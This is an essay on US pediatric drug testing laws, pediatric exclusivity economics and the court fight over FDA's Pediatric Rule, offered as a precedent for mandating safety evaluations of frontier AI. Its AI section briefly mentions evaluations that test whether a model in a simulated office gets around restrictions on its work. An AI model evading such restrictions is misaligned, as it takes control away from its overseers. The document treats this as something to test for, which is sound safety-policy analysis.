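# US pediatric drug testing laws as a precedent for requiring AI safety evaluations

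## Untested medicines for children and the question for AI

The US Congress passed the Best Pharmaceuticals for Children Act of 2002 (BPCA) and the Pediatric Research Equity Act of 2003 (PREA) to get medicines tested in children. Both laws work through the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines and their labeling, the official prescribing information that lists the doses and age groups for which studies have shown a drug to work. Under BPCA, a company that completes the pediatric studies the FDA asks for keeps generic competitors out for six more months. PREA lets the FDA require pediatric studies. A drug's sponsor is the company that owns its application or approval and would run any further studies.

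The history of these laws is relevant to a current problem in AI governance. Developers of the most capable AI models also largely decide whether and how anyone tests their products for dangers.

### Prescribing without pediatric data

FDA approves a drug for a stated condition in a stated population, based on evidence that the sponsor supplies. It does not regulate the practice of medicine, which is left to the states and professional associations. Once a drug is on the market for adults, a physician may therefore lawfully prescribe it to a six-year-old. This is called off-label prescribing, and *FDA's Authority to Ensure That Drugs Prescribed to Children Are Safe*, a background report for Congress by Thaul, says that it accounts for most prescriptions for children. The company may not promote a use that is missing from the labeling, but the law does not stop it from earning money on that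 use.

For a long time, many doctors thought this arrangement was kinder because they considered it unethical to enroll children in experiments. In *Science, Challenges, and Children*, a talk she gave as FDA commissioner, Henney credits the American Academy of Pediatrics with reversing the argument in 1977. The Academy pointed out that without trials, every prescription for a child was an uncontrolled experiment.

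Scaling an adult dose down by weight can give a child the wrong dose, because children's bodies often process a drug differently, kilogram for kilogram, than adults' bodies do. Under steady dosing, the average concentration of a drug in the blood equals the rate at which the drug enters the body divided by clearance, the volume of blood that the body frees of the drug per unit of time. A newborn with half an adult's clearance per kilogram therefore has about twice the adult concentration on the same per-kilogram dose. One example is the opioid fentanyl, which anesthetists widely gave to infants although it had no labeling for children under two. FDA's *Regulations Requiring Manufacturers To Assess the Safety and Effectiveness of New Drugs* (1997) cites studies in which comparable doses per kilogram produced concentrations two to three times higher in newborns than in adults.

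The weight rule can also give children too little of a drug. The Institute of Medicine's *Safe and Effective Medicines for Children* (2012) reports that children under five need more of the seizure drug gabapentin than expected. With fluvoxamine, a drug for obsessive compulsive disorder, adolescents need higher doses than adults while girls of 8 to 11 need lower ones, so no single correction factor would fix the weight rule even for that one drug.

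The antibiotic chloramphenicol shows the harm a wrong guess can do. In 1959 a doctor in Cincinnati reported that newborns on the drug had developed swollen abdomens, vomiting, bluish skin and cardiovascular collapse, which doctors came to call gray baby syndrome. *Learning Lessons from Adverse Drug Reactions in Children* (Sammons and Choonara, 2016) counts three deaths in that first report; FDA counts five, and 18 in a later report. The infants' immature livers could not clear the drug, which built up to toxic levels. When doctors began giving chloramphenicol to newborns, nobody had studied how newborns metabolize any drug.

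*Chloramphenicol-induced gray baby syndrome* reproduces the daily chloramphenicol doses that the Massachusetts Medical Society recommended in 1960: 100 milligrams per kilogram for infants over 30 days old, 50 for full-term newborns and 25 for preterm ones. A doctor who scaled the older infant's dose to a preterm baby by weight alone would have given four times the recommended amount. *Studying the Evolving Knowledge of Adverse Drug Reactions* notes that US labeling still halves the daily pediatric dose for full-term newborns up to two weeks old. The missing study does not seem to have been difficult, since researchers demonstrated the impaired metabolism within about a year of the first deaths.

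### Why sponsors did not test

Companies left many drugs untested in children largely for financial reasons. Children make up about a quarter of the US population and are usually healthy, so for most drugs they are a small market. Even in asthma, a common childhood condition, adults are three-quarters of the patients. A pediatric trial may enroll fewer people than an adult one, but many of its fixed costs are the same. The Institute of Medicine adds that doctors could prescribe adult drugs to children anyway, so sponsors already had pediatric sales without paying for a study.

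A pediatric study could also produce results unfavorable to the drug. In 2008, the sponsor of omalizumab, an asthma drug for patients aged 12 and over, submitted a study of children aged 6 to 11. After reviewing it, FDA had the labeling revised to state that the balance of risk and benefit did not support use in that age group. This result was valuable to doctors and parents, but the prospect of one like it gives a company reason to hesitate before starting such a study.

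Pediatric trials are difficult to run. Children range from premature newborns to teenagers, and a sponsor may need enough participants in each age group to draw useful conclusions. Recruiting them takes more sites, and sponsors studying the same condition may compete for the same few patients. Toddlers cannot swallow tablets, so someone has to develop a liquid version. Parents must consent, and federal rules largely forbid enrolling healthy children in the kind of early studies that adult drug development relies on. Off-label prescribing also makes recruitment harder, because a family that can get the drug from its own doctor has little reason to join a trial.

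Fear of lawsuits also discouraged pediatric research and labeling. The Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions notes in *Pediatric Research Equity Act of 2003* (2003) that the time limit for suing can stop running while the injured person is a child, which leaves a sponsor exposed for longer. Thaul points out that compensation is also hard to predict when the person harmed has no earnings record. A commenter on FDA's 1994 rule argued that a company might reasonably decline to add a pediatric use to a label even where the evidence supported it, because tests in adults might not be a sufficient defense if a child were harmed.

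This settled the matter only because sponsors had no general duty to test drugs in children. US drug law lets sponsors decide which uses to claim for a product, and a sponsor that claimed only adult uses needed evidence only for those. FDA maintained that it could require pediatric studies case by case, but it imposed no general requirement before 1998.

### Two rules that asked for information

FDA made its first attempt in 1979, with a rule that created a "Pediatric use" subsection in drug labeling. Any recommendation there had to rest on adequate and well-controlled studies in children, unless the agency waived the requirement. Without such studies, a sponsor could simply state that safety and effectiveness in children had not been established. Henney remarks that the rule gave companies no incentive to run studies and no penalty for not running them, and that few trials followed. The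 rule may even have discouraged pediatric labeling, because many manufacturers apparently did not realize that they could get a waiver.

The second attempt, FDA's *Specific Requirements on Content and Format of Labeling for Human Prescription Drugs* (1994), was meant to make compliance easier. Where a disease and a drug's effects are similar enough in adults and children, the rule let sponsors rely on adult trials for effectiveness and add pediatric data on dosing and safety as needed. Sponsors had until December 1996 to review their existing data and, if the data justified it, apply for better labeling. If not, they could again use the disclaimer. FDA said explicitly that the rule did not require new pediatric studies.

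FDA's *Regulations Requiring Manufacturers to Assess the Safety and Effectiveness of New Drugs* (1998) reports that sponsors filed labeling changes for about 430 products, out of thousands on the market. Roughly 75 percent of the filings did not significantly improve the information on pediatric use, and over half of all filings only asked to add the disclaimer. About 65 gave adequate information for all the relevant age groups, and about 35 more did so for some of them. The rule brought out some knowledge that companies already had, but it could not supply knowledge that nobody had yet produced.

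New drugs were no better labeled for children. FDA counted the new molecular entities (drugs with an active ingredient it had never approved before) that it thought could be useful in children, and checked how many had any pediatric labeling when approved.

| Year of approval | Potentially useful in children | With some pediatric labeling |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 16 | 9 (56%) |
| 1996 | 40 | 15 (37%) |
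| 1997 | 27 | 9 (33%) |

These numbers are small, and the 1998 rule gives the first row as 9 of 17, which is not 56 percent. They are better evidence that labeling failed to improve than that it got worse. They may also overstate how well drugs were labeled for children, since a drug with labeling for one age group counted even if younger children were using it too. Another often-quoted figure, that 80 percent of new drugs approved from 1984 to 1989 had no pediatric information, overstates the gap because it includes drugs that no child would need. FDA estimated that excluding those drugs might have raised the share with labeling from 20 percent to as much as 42 percent.

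Promises to study a drug later did not fill the gap. Sponsors of seven of the drugs approved in 1991 had committed to study them in children after approval, but by late 1998 only one of the seven had pediatric labeling.

Meanwhile, doctors kept prescribing drugs to children without adequate labeling for their age. Using sales-research data for 1994, FDA listed the ten drugs that outpatient doctors most often prescribed this way. Together they accounted for over 5 million such prescriptions in a year. Albuterol solution for asthma led with 1.6 million for children under 12. The list also included Ritalin, with 226,000 prescriptions for children under six, and Prozac, with 349,000 for those under 16, including 3,000 for infants under one.

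FDA concluded that voluntary efforts had not worked, and in August 1997 it proposed to require studies. It added that financial incentives might help too but were largely beyond its authority. Karst (2026), in *The Dark Side of PREA*, and Thaul between them date the main steps that followed:

- 1997: Congress created pediatric exclusivity, the six-month reward for completing studies that FDA had requested.
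- 1998: FDA issued its Pediatric Rule, which required studies of new drugs and of some drugs already on sale.
- 2002: Congress renewed the reward in BPCA, and a federal court struck down the Pediatric Rule because FDA had lacked the authority to issue it.
- 2003: Congress supplied that authority in PREA.
- 2007: Congress renewed both laws and required labeling to report the results of the studies, even inconclusive ones.
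- 2012: Congress told FDA to send noncompliance letters to sponsors that missed their deadlines, and to publish them.
- 2026: Congress exposed sponsors that fail to show due diligence to financial and criminal penalties.

### The question for AI

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, answer medical questions and plan a series of actions on a computer, so its developer cannot list every use in advance. A safety evaluation is a structured test of whether a model can do serious harm, can help someone else do it, or tends to do it. One evaluation might measure how much a model helps a novice with the steps of making a biological weapon. Another might test whether a model in a simulated office gets around the restrictions on its work.

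As drug companies once did with pediatric testing, AI developers choose whether to test their models. A frontier model can reach the public before anyone has answered a particular question about its dangers. The developer controls access to the model and is best placed to find the answer, but testing takes time and staff, and a bad result may delay a release. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. A rule asking developers to publish whatever safety information they already have would resemble FDA's 1994 rule and would probably share its main weakness.

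Under the system Congress built after 1997, sponsors of drugs already on sale were first offered a reward for pediatric studies, and the Pediatric Research Equity Act (PREA) let FDA compel those who refused it. For new drugs, PREA required pediatric studies from the start, whether or not the sponsor wanted the reward, though FDA could excuse or postpone them. Anyone borrowing from these laws for AI has to decide which arrangement to copy, and whether a model that its developer updates every few months is more like a new drug or one already on sale. The practical question is whether a reward backed by compulsion can produce the missing tests when developers may choose whether and how to be tested.

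## The reward of six extra months without generic competition

*Pediatric Drug Research* (2007), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, covers a period when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) simply asked for pediatric studies. Sponsors completed only 11 of the 71 studies that FDA requested from 1991 to 1996. In the Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act of 1997, Congress offered to reward such studies with pediatric exclusivity, which adds six months to a drug's existing patent or market protection. The provision expired on January 1, 2002. The Best Pharmaceuticals for Children Act (BPCA) revived it three days later, and Congress removed the expiry date in 2012.

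Six extra months can be worth a great deal because prices fall sharply once generic copies arrive. The antipsychotic Latuda, for example, cost $44.85 a unit in 2021, and by 2023 a generic version sold for 26 cents, according to *Mismatch between the cost to perform pediatric extension trials and the cost* (Love, Ress and Cassedy, 2023), a briefing note from the advocacy group Knowledge Ecology International.

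### From proposal to written request

The company usually starts the process by sending FDA a proposal for the pediatric studies it would do in return for exclusivity. FDA now has 120 days to accept, change or reject the proposal. In a written request, FDA asks a sponsor for specified studies in children by a set date, and the sponsor may decline. According to *Drug Development for Pediatric Populations*, FDA had received 610 proposals and issued 394 written requests by the end of August 2010. Of those requests, 320 began as proposals, and FDA issued the other 74 on its own initiative.

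Companies can propose studies to FDA, which gives them a large say in which drugs get studied. They have the most reason to propose studies of drugs for which six more months of sales are worth the most. FDA filters the proposals. From 2002 to 2005, 51 of 134 did not lead to a written request, although some sponsors later submitted a revised version that did.

FDA may issue a written request only if it finds that information about the drug's use in children may produce health benefits for them. According to the Institute of Medicine, a request names the disease, the age groups, the number of children and the outcomes to measure. It sets the statistical power of each study, meaning the chance of detecting an effect of a given size if there is one. It also covers known safety concerns, the need for a form of the drug that children can take, and the deadline for the report. FDA can amend these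 terms, for instance when a sponsor cannot find enough children to enroll.

A request can cover uses that FDA has not approved in adults. In one case, FDA asked for a study of whether a prostate cancer drug worked against early puberty in boys.

The sponsor then has 180 days to answer under *Pediatric studies of drugs*, the section of the U.S. Code that contains the exclusivity provision. It must either agree and say when the studies will begin, or decline and give its reasons. The 1997 law did not require an answer, so a company could ignore a request. A sponsor that declines forfeits the reward for that request, and if the drug is already on sale, FDA may consider requiring a study.

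### Paying for the study whatever it finds

The studies sponsors agree to are often large. By the end of 2005, sponsors had submitted results for 59 written requests under BPCA, covering 143 studies and more than 25,000 children. The smallest program enrolled 11 children and the largest 2,517.

Once the reports arrive, FDA has 180 days to accept or reject them. The law limits FDA to checking whether the studies fairly respond to the written request, whether the sponsor followed commonly accepted scientific principles, and whether it reported the results in the required form. FDA does not judge at this stage whether the drug works in children or is safe for them, so a sponsor earns the same six months even if its drug fails in every trial.

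A bonus for favorable results alone would have left sponsors carrying the risk of an unfavorable finding, as with omalizumab. It would also have undervalued some of the most useful findings. GAO describes several that came out of BPCA studies:

- Five studies of sumatriptan, a migraine drug, did not establish that it was safe and effective in children, and reports from ordinary use included strokes and loss of vision. The labeling now advises against giving it to anyone under 18.
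- Children with tumors who took the cancer drug irinotecan had faster disease progression and died sooner.
- Children aged 2 to 4 who weigh less than 44 pounds need twice the adult dose of the seizure drug oxcarbazepine, relative to body weight.

The arrangement's weakness is that FDA can grant the reward before it has fully examined the data. When GAO wrote, FDA had only 90 days to decide on exclusivity but aimed to finish its scientific review in 180. In one case, the longer review showed that children in the studies had not received the treatments as the sponsor had described them. FDA had already granted exclusivity, which it might not have done had it known. Congress has since given the agency 180 days for the exclusivity decision too.

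### What the six months attach to

Pediatric exclusivity adds six months to the end of protections the drug already has, so a drug with none left gets no reward. It keeps generics off the market for six months after a patent expires. It also extends the market protection for a new active ingredient from five years to five and a half, and for a rare-disease drug from seven years to seven and a half.

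FDA applies the extension to all of the sponsor's protected products that contain the same active moiety, the part of the molecule responsible for the drug's effect. A company that develops and tests a liquid for toddlers also gets six more months for its adult tablets, for every approved use. The sponsor of risedronate (Actonel) studied it in children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a disease of fragile bones, and received six more months without generic competition in the drug's three approved uses, all for osteoporosis in adults.

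A company can earn the full reward only once for each drug. Studies done under a second written request can add six months only to the three-year protection that the law gives a newly approved use, and they cannot extend the patents again.

Since 2007, FDA has had to make its decision at least nine months before the existing protection expires, or the sponsor does not get the extra six months. Sponsors could previously file close to the expiry date, which delayed generic competitors while FDA deliberated. Some generic companies had to destroy product they had already made because it would have expired before they could sell it.

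### The sponsor's calculation

Leaving aside any legal duty to run the studies, a sponsor weighing a written request can compare two amounts:

net return = extra profit from six months without generics − cost of the studies

Li, Eisenstein and colleagues estimated both amounts for nine drugs in *Economic Return of Clinical Trials Performed Under the Pediatric Exclusivity Program* (2007). They sorted the 59 drugs whose sponsors had submitted pediatric data from 2002 to 2004 into nine medical areas and took one from each, choosing the most recent application with the most complete data. They estimated trial costs from industry databases of clinical trial contracts and took sales from market audits. When they had both a low and a high cost estimate, they used the high one, because the cost-estimating software was mostly used for adult trials and, in their experience, trials in children cost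 more.

With their adjustments, the calculation is:

net return = ½ × S × m × (1 − t) ÷ (1 + r)^T − C × (1 − t)

S is annual US sales after discounts and returns, and m is the share of sales left after variable costs such as production and marketing, which they put at 50 percent. The tax rate t is 30 percent. T is the number of years until the protected period ends, and r is the annual discount rate of 8 percent applied to later income. C is the cost of the studies, adjusted for when the sponsor spent the money. The formula includes a factor of one half because exclusivity lasts half a year.

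The table works the formula for two of the nine drugs, in millions of dollars.

| | Diabetes drug | Antibiotic |
|---|---|---|
| Annual sales after discounts and returns | 1,453.3 | 28.3 |
| Left after variable costs and tax | 508.6 | 9.9 |
| Years until protection ends | 7.7 | 1.9 |
| Discounted value of a full year | 280.9 | 8.6 |
| Discounted value of six months | 140.4 | 4.3 |
| Cost of the studies after tax | 6.2 | 13.2 |
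| Net return | 134.3 | −8.9 |

The diabetes company ran a single trial with 195 patients and made $134 million. The resulting label says that the data are insufficient to recommend the drug for children. The antibiotic company ran four trials with 614 patients and lost $9 million. Its trials led FDA to approve the drug for children from about three months of age. The size of the reward depends on how well the drug already sells, mostly to adults, and not on how much the study helps children.

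Taxes reduce the sponsor's gain and its costs by the same proportion, so they do not affect whether a study is profitable. If the extension will start soon, the sponsor profits when the drug's annual sales are more than four times the cost of the studies. At the median cost that Li and colleagues found, $12.3 million per written request, the threshold is about $49 million in annual sales. It rises by 8 percent for each year the sponsor must wait for the extension.

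### What sponsors earned

Eight of the nine drugs made money. The median net return was $134.3 million, for the diabetes drug, and the highest was $507.9 million, for an acid reflux drug. The sample was unusually lucrative. Five of the nine drugs had annual sales above $1 billion, compared with 13 of the 59 from which Li and colleagues drew them. Median annual sales among the 59 were about $181 million, so the typical sponsor probably earned much less than $134 million, but still enough to justify a study of ordinary cost.

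The estimates also overstate the net return. They leave out the cost of studies in young animals, of developing a liquid or chewable form, and of filing with FDA. And they count everything the drug earns in the six months as a gain from exclusivity, as if generics would otherwise have taken every sale from the first day.

Sarpatwari, Bendicksen and colleagues (2024), in *Pediatric Exclusivity Revenues for Cancer Drugs*, handle that second point better by assuming that generics replace 55 percent of the brand's use in their first six months. If the same share applied to the diabetes drug above, its gain would fall from $140 million to about $77 million and its net return to about $71 million. The sales needed to break even at the median study cost would rise from $49 million to about $90 million.

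Their own study covers four cancer drugs. They began with nine that had earned exclusivity through trials led by the Children's Oncology Group, a nonprofit network that the National Cancer Institute supports, and kept the four with usable revenue data. They used the network's records of company payments to estimate the cost of all 12 trials that FDA had requested for these drugs, and added a 10 percent cost of capital. The trials cost an average of $39 million per drug, and exclusivity brought in an average of $309 million.

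| Drug | Revenue from exclusivity, $ millions | New pediatric use approved |
|---|---|---|
| Ruxolitinib | 741 | No |
| Dasatinib | 389 | Yes |
| Sunitinib | 65 | No |
| Eribulin | 42 | No |

Under other assumptions about capital costs and generic competition, the average cost ranged from $20 million to $75 million and the average revenue from $228 million to $400 million. The revenue figures don't subtract the cost of making and selling the drug. Those for ruxolitinib and eribulin are forecasts, because the authors did not expect generics of either before 2027. Still, the spread among the four drugs matches the earlier study. Ruxolitinib's six months are worth almost 18 times as much as eribulin's, which bring in little more than the average cost of the trials.

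*Do the Rewards of Pediatric Exclusivity Outweigh the Benefits?* (Brennan, 2018) describes a study with similar results from a larger sample of 54 drugs that received exclusivity between 2007 and 2012. The median net return was $176 million, or 680 percent of what the sponsor had invested. For 31 of the drugs, at least one study showed the drug to be safe and effective in children.

### Requests accepted, requests refused and labels changed

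From January 2002 through December 2005, FDA issued 214 written requests for drugs that still had patent or market protection. Sponsors accepted 173 of them (81 percent) and declined 41. By the end of 2005, sponsors had finished the studies for 59 requests. FDA had ruled on 55 of those and granted exclusivity for 52.

The 81 percent combines two groups of requests. FDA had first issued 146 of them under the 1997 law and reissued them when BPCA took effect, and sponsors declined 14 percent of these. They declined 20 of the 68 new requests, or 29 percent. FDA did not record the reasons, but its officials offered GAO some explanations. Companies were more likely to have studied the most profitable or most easily tested drugs first. FDA sometimes wanted larger and costlier studies than the company had planned, even when the company had proposed the work. BPCA had also ended an exemption from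 filing fees, which ran as high as $767,400 in 2006. These explanations are all consistent with the reward being fixed, because the same six months persuades fewer companies to run studies as the remaining drugs become less profitable or harder to test.

Labels changed for 45 of the 52 drugs (87 percent) that earned exclusivity under BPCA in those years. Thaul counts from the start of the program in 1997 and finds the same share, 118 of 136 drugs. But she also compares the 118 with all 338 written requests that FDA had issued, which gives 35 percent.

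The 87 percent figure indicates that completed studies nearly always taught doctors something. The 35 percent figure better measures the program's reach, but it makes the program look weaker than it was. Thaul treats the remaining 65 percent as drugs whose makers turned the offer down, but many of those studies were still in progress. GAO counted 114 accepted requests with studies under way at the end of 2005. A fair reading is that by 2007 about a third of the requests had led to a label change, and many of the rest still might.

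Label changes often meant that doctors should stop prescribing a drug to children or prescribe it differently. Of the 59 drugs in the 2002–2004 group, 12 turned out not to be effective in children, nine gained new pediatric safety information and five had dosing changes. Some drugs were in more than one of these categories.

The results could be slow to reach the label. After the sponsor submitted its results, it and FDA took almost nine months on average to agree on new wording. For 18 of the 45 drugs, agreement took between 238 and 1,055 days, usually because FDA needed more data or analysis. The blood pressure drug amlodipine earned exclusivity in 2001, but the label of its best-known brand, Norvasc, did not change until 2004.

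The pediatric studies could come very late. All four cancer drugs in the 2024 study earned their exclusivity between 11 and 13 years after FDA first approved them. One reason is that the extra six months begin when the existing protection ends, no matter when the sponsor does the work, so a sponsor that finishes early gains no additional sales and spends the money sooner. The deadline in the written request and the nine-month cutoff limit how late a sponsor can finish.

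### Drugs the reward did not reach

The clearest gap was older drugs, because once a drug has lost its patent and market protection, there is usually nothing for the six months to extend. By 2005 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, had named 40 such drugs that needed pediatric studies. FDA issued written requests for 16, and sponsors declined all but one. From BPCA's renewal in 2007 until 2011, no sponsor accepted such a request. Many of these drugs were in regular use, including lithium for bipolar disorder and lorazepam for prolonged seizures.

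The reward was also a weak incentive for drugs with modest sales or expensive studies. Sponsors declined 41 percent of requests to study drugs for bacterial and other nonviral infections and 36 percent of those for lung drugs, compared with 19 percent overall. Both kinds of illness are common in childhood. The antibiotic in the table above shows why a company might refuse, though one example cannot explain the whole pattern.

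Newborns were a third group, and judging by the history of chloramphenicol, they may have had the most to gain. BPCA had directed FDA to include them in its requests where appropriate. Yet only four of the 68 new requests FDA issued under BPCA through 2005 required studies in newborns, and none of those issued for protected drugs in 2004 or 2005 did. FDA officials replied that many requests covered children from birth to age two, so they might include some newborns anyway, and that including newborns in some studies would be medically or ethically wrong. Since 2012, FDA has had to give a reason in any written request that leaves newborns out.

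Most biological medicines, such as vaccines and antibodies, were not covered by the program until Congress extended it to them in 2010. The extra six months still lengthen only their market protection, not their patents.

FDA had predicted much of this when it issued its Pediatric Rule in 1998. It warned that companies would favor the drugs for which six extra months were worth most and would tend to turn down costly studies in the youngest children. Still, two national surveys found that four or five of the ten drugs most often prescribed to children had been studied under BPCA.

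### Whether the public pays too much

Patients, private insurers and government programs fund the reward by paying the brand price for six more months when they could have had a generic, and most of them are buying for adults. Love and colleagues argue that this is often an extremely expensive way to get pediatric data. For mirabegron, a bladder drug, the FDA requested one trial with six evaluable patients and another with at least 44. Medicare and Medicaid, the two largest public insurance programs, together spent about $2 billion on the drug in 2021.

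Half a year of that spending is about $1 billion, though the programs would have saved only part of it, since generics take over a market gradually. The number of patients is also a poor guide to what a trial costs. The gap is wide enough that the objection still holds after both corrections. Love and colleagues add that FDA doesn't estimate what the studies it requests will cost or what the extension will cost the public, so nobody in government checks whether the trade is reasonable for a given drug.

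Cheaper methods had already failed before the reward existed. The labeling rules of 1979 and 1994 had achieved little, and sponsors completed only 11 requested studies in the six years before the reward. Under BPCA, they agreed to 173 requests in four years. Compulsion may explain some of the increase, first under FDA's Pediatric Rule and then under PREA. But sponsors took on many studies of drugs already on sale, where FDA rarely if ever used compulsion, and those studies are hard to explain without the reward.

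That is a good argument for paying sponsors something. It is a much weaker argument for giving every drug the same six months, whether they are worth $4 million or $500 million. One proposal before Congress in 2007 would have cut the extension to three months. Li and colleagues calculate that eight of their nine drugs would still have made money, with a median net return of $64 million. They warn that companies might then stop testing less profitable medicines, such as those for infections and high blood pressure. Their antibiotic lost money even with six months, so it is weak evidence about the effect of the cut. The blood pressure drug supports their warning better. Its net return would have dropped from $41 million to $15 million, or to about $4 million if generics would have taken 55 percent of its sales, and $4 million is little compensation for the risk of a bad result.

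Shortening the extension for every drug would therefore save the most money on the best sellers, but it would lose studies of the drugs that sell least. The study of 54 drugs that Brennan describes suggests a fixed award for each requested study, which the sponsor could claim on completing it. The reward would then no longer depend on adult sales, and companies would not have to wait several years for their money. The study also suggests that direct federal funding might cost consumers less in the long run. NIH's budget supports this, since in 2005 the agency expected to spend $52.5 million on studies answering seven written requests for older drugs, well under half of the median net return from a single drug in the 2007 study.

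Both alternatives, however, need Congress to fund them, and its record is poor. BPCA authorized $200 million for studies of older drugs in 2002 alone, but by 2007 Congress had appropriated nothing specifically for them, and NIH was paying for them out of its general research funds. Pediatric exclusivity never had this problem because its cost is spread through the price of medicines and is not a line in the federal budget.

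## The requirement for new drugs and how it joined the reward

FDA issued the Pediatric Rule in December 1998 to cover the drugs it expected to go untested in children despite the reward. A federal court struck the rule down in October 2002, but Congress wrote most of it into PREA in 2003, so its design still applies to new drugs.

### What the 1998 rule demanded

From April 1, 1999, when the rule took effect, FDA presumed that every new drug needed pediatric studies, and a sponsor that wanted to skip them had to justify a waiver. The requirement covered any application for a new active ingredient, use, dosage form, dosing schedule or route of administration. Sponsors had to submit enough data to judge whether the drug was safe and effective in each relevant age group, and to set doses for the groups it helped. For drugs already on sale, FDA had to justify requiring studies.

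The rule also moved planning for pediatric studies earlier in drug development. According to the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions' *Amending the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act to Require Labeling* (2002), these studies became a topic for FDA's meetings with a sponsor before human trials, after mid-stage trials and before an application. If a sponsor refused to comply, FDA could ask a court to declare its drug misbranded, a legal status that applies to drugs that break labeling or related rules and exposes them to seizure or an injunction.

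From April 1999 through March 2002, the rule covered 404 applications. FDA fully excused about 138 of them, usually because of safety concerns or because children do not get the disease. The other 266 or so needed studies in at least one age group. By June 2003, 129 applications contained full or partial pediatric information, and FDA credited 67 of those to the rule alone.

FDA reached the figure of 67 by leaving out applications in which the reward had played a part and drugs developed mainly for children. That method cannot show what sponsors would have done without the rule. A third of the potentially useful new drugs approved in 1997 had some pediatric labeling before any such requirement existed, so some of the 67 would probably have come without it. Still, 67 is large compared with the 72 drugs that had earned exclusivity by the same month, especially since the reward had been available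 for longer.

### Why the court struck the rule down

The Association of American Physicians and Surgeons, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and Consumer Alert sued FDA over the rule. In March 2002, FDA told the court that it would suspend the rule for two years, but it backed away from the plan within days amid protests described in KFF Health News' *FDA Criticized for Suggesting Suspension of Pediatric Clinical Trials Requirement*.

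An agency has only the powers that Congress gives it. Judge Henry Kennedy (2002), in *FDA Does Not Have The Authority to Require Pediatric Testing of Drugs*, examined two main parts of existing drug law that FDA claimed gave it the power to require pediatric testing.

FDA pointed to its power over labeling. Labeling is misleading under the law if it omits important facts about customary uses of a drug, and doctors customarily gave many adult drugs to children. Kennedy called the question close, but he found it hard to derive a power to order new research from a power over labels. He also noted that the rule mainly affected new drugs, which have no customary use yet.

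FDA also relied on the requirement that a drug be safe and effective for the uses "prescribed, recommended, or suggested" in its labeling. It argued that labeling could suggest use in children even while disclaiming it, because such use was likely. The plaintiffs pointed out that FDA's own regulations prescribed the disclaimer. Kennedy answered that a label does not suggest a use that it disclaims, and that FDA's reading would let the agency regulate every off-label use that a manufacturer knew to be common. He also quoted a 1992 speech in which David Kessler, then FDA commissioner, told pediatricians that "if an application contains indications only for adults, we're stuck."

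The reward also counted against the rule. Congress had chosen in 1997 to reward voluntary studies and renewed that choice in BPCA, which also allowed someone else to do a study with public or donated money if the sponsor declined. Kennedy held that FDA could not add a mandate to that scheme. He admitted that the legislative history was mixed, since Congress knew about the rule and had neither endorsed nor rejected it. He was ruling only on FDA's authority, and he conceded that the rule "may well be a better policy tool" than the one Congress had enacted, as quoted by CancerNetwork.

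This part of the ruling points to a risk for AI policy. If Congress rewarded voluntary safety testing without mentioning mandatory testing, a court could treat the reward as evidence that Congress had decided against requiring tests.

Six senators replied in additional views printed with the 2003 report of the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. One of them was Christopher Dodd. Kennedy had quoted Dodd's account of the 1997 debate to show that Congress considered a mandate and chose a reward. The senators argued that FDA may infer a product's intended use from more than its maker's claims, as it had when regulating fluoride toothpaste, sunscreen and tanning booths. But Kennedy had already distinguished such cases, which concern whether a product is a drug at all, from the one before him, which concerned what the sponsor of an acknowledged drug must prove.

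Their better argument was, in effect, that a child who takes an asthma drug for asthma is using it for its approved purpose, and that being a child no more makes that use off-label than being a woman does. On this view, FDA was only asking for data on a representative sample of the likely patients. Kennedy mentioned the point in his opinion but moved on to what a label suggests without really answering it. Two pediatric organizations had permission to appeal, but PREA soon gave FDA the authority explicitly.

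### What PREA requires of a new drug

PREA became law in December 2003 and applied retroactively to applications submitted since April 1999. The six senators had warned that an earlier draft, which covered only applications submitted since October 2002, could lose more than 300 studies that the rule already required sponsors to do.

The committee's report described the old rule as a backstop to the reward, for use where voluntary studies fell short. Seven senators objected, including Mike DeWine, who had introduced the bill. They accepted that description for drugs already on sale, but pointed out that the bill did not make FDA wait for voluntary measures to fail before requiring studies of a new drug.

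The U.S. Code's *Research into pediatric uses* keeps the rule's five triggers: a new active ingredient, use, dosage form, dosing schedule or route of administration. Any of these obliges the sponsor to submit a pediatric assessment with its application. The assessment must contain enough data to do two things:

- judge the drug's safety and effectiveness for the claimed uses in all relevant pediatric age groups
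- support a dose for each age group in which the drug is safe and effective

Under the Pediatric Research Equity Act (PREA), the sponsor must gather the data with a form of the drug that suits each age group, which may mean developing a liquid. Ordinary generic copies do not trigger PREA because they have no new active ingredient, indication, dosage form, dosing regimen or route of administration.

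PREA thus kept the principle Kennedy had relied on, that sponsors decide which uses to claim. A company that seeks approval of a drug for migraine in adults must also assess it for migraine in children, but not for epilepsy, even if pediatricians prescribe it for that.

Since 2012 a sponsor has also had to send FDA a pediatric study plan, normally within 60 days of the meeting that follows mid-stage trials. The plan outlines the studies and any waiver or deferral the sponsor wants. FDA then has 90 days to meet the sponsor or comment in writing, and the sponsor has another 90 days to document an agreed plan. If the application does not comply, FDA can refuse to accept it for review or decline to approve it as it stands, according to FDA's draft guidance *Pediatric Drug Development* (2023).

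### Using adult data

Like the 1994 labeling rule, PREA lets adult trials establish a drug's effectiveness in children if the disease and the drug's effects are similar enough in adults and children, so a full set of pediatric trials is not always required. The sponsor usually adds a smaller pediatric study to find the right dose, for example by measuring how the drug moves through children's bodies. FDA may also extend results from one pediatric age group to another. Its reviewers must briefly document the science behind either kind of extrapolation.

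Inferring a drug's effectiveness in children from adult studies spares children unnecessary trials, but the judgment that children and adults are similar enough can be wrong. The statute allows the inference only for effectiveness. The Senate committee had cautioned that inferring safety might not be appropriate, because a drug might have different side effects in children. International practice has since become more open to inferring safety. FDA's *E11A Pediatric Extrapolation* (2024) announces final guidance, prepared with other countries' regulators, that discusses how to extrapolate safety as well as effectiveness.

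### Waivers and deferrals

A waiver excuses the sponsor from a required study, either for all children or for particular age groups. The Institute of Medicine's *Policy Framework for BPCA and PREA* (2012) gives examples of FDA's reasons for granting waivers.

| Ground for a waiver | Example |
|---|---|
| Studies are impossible or highly impracticable | Gralise, for nerve pain after shingles, which children generally do not get |
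| Strong evidence suggests that the drug would be unsafe or ineffective in children | Egrifta, for excess abdominal fat in some HIV patients, which could cause excessive growth |
| The drug offers no meaningful benefit over existing treatments, and few children are likely to use it | Laviv, a cell treatment for wrinkles beside the nose and mouth |
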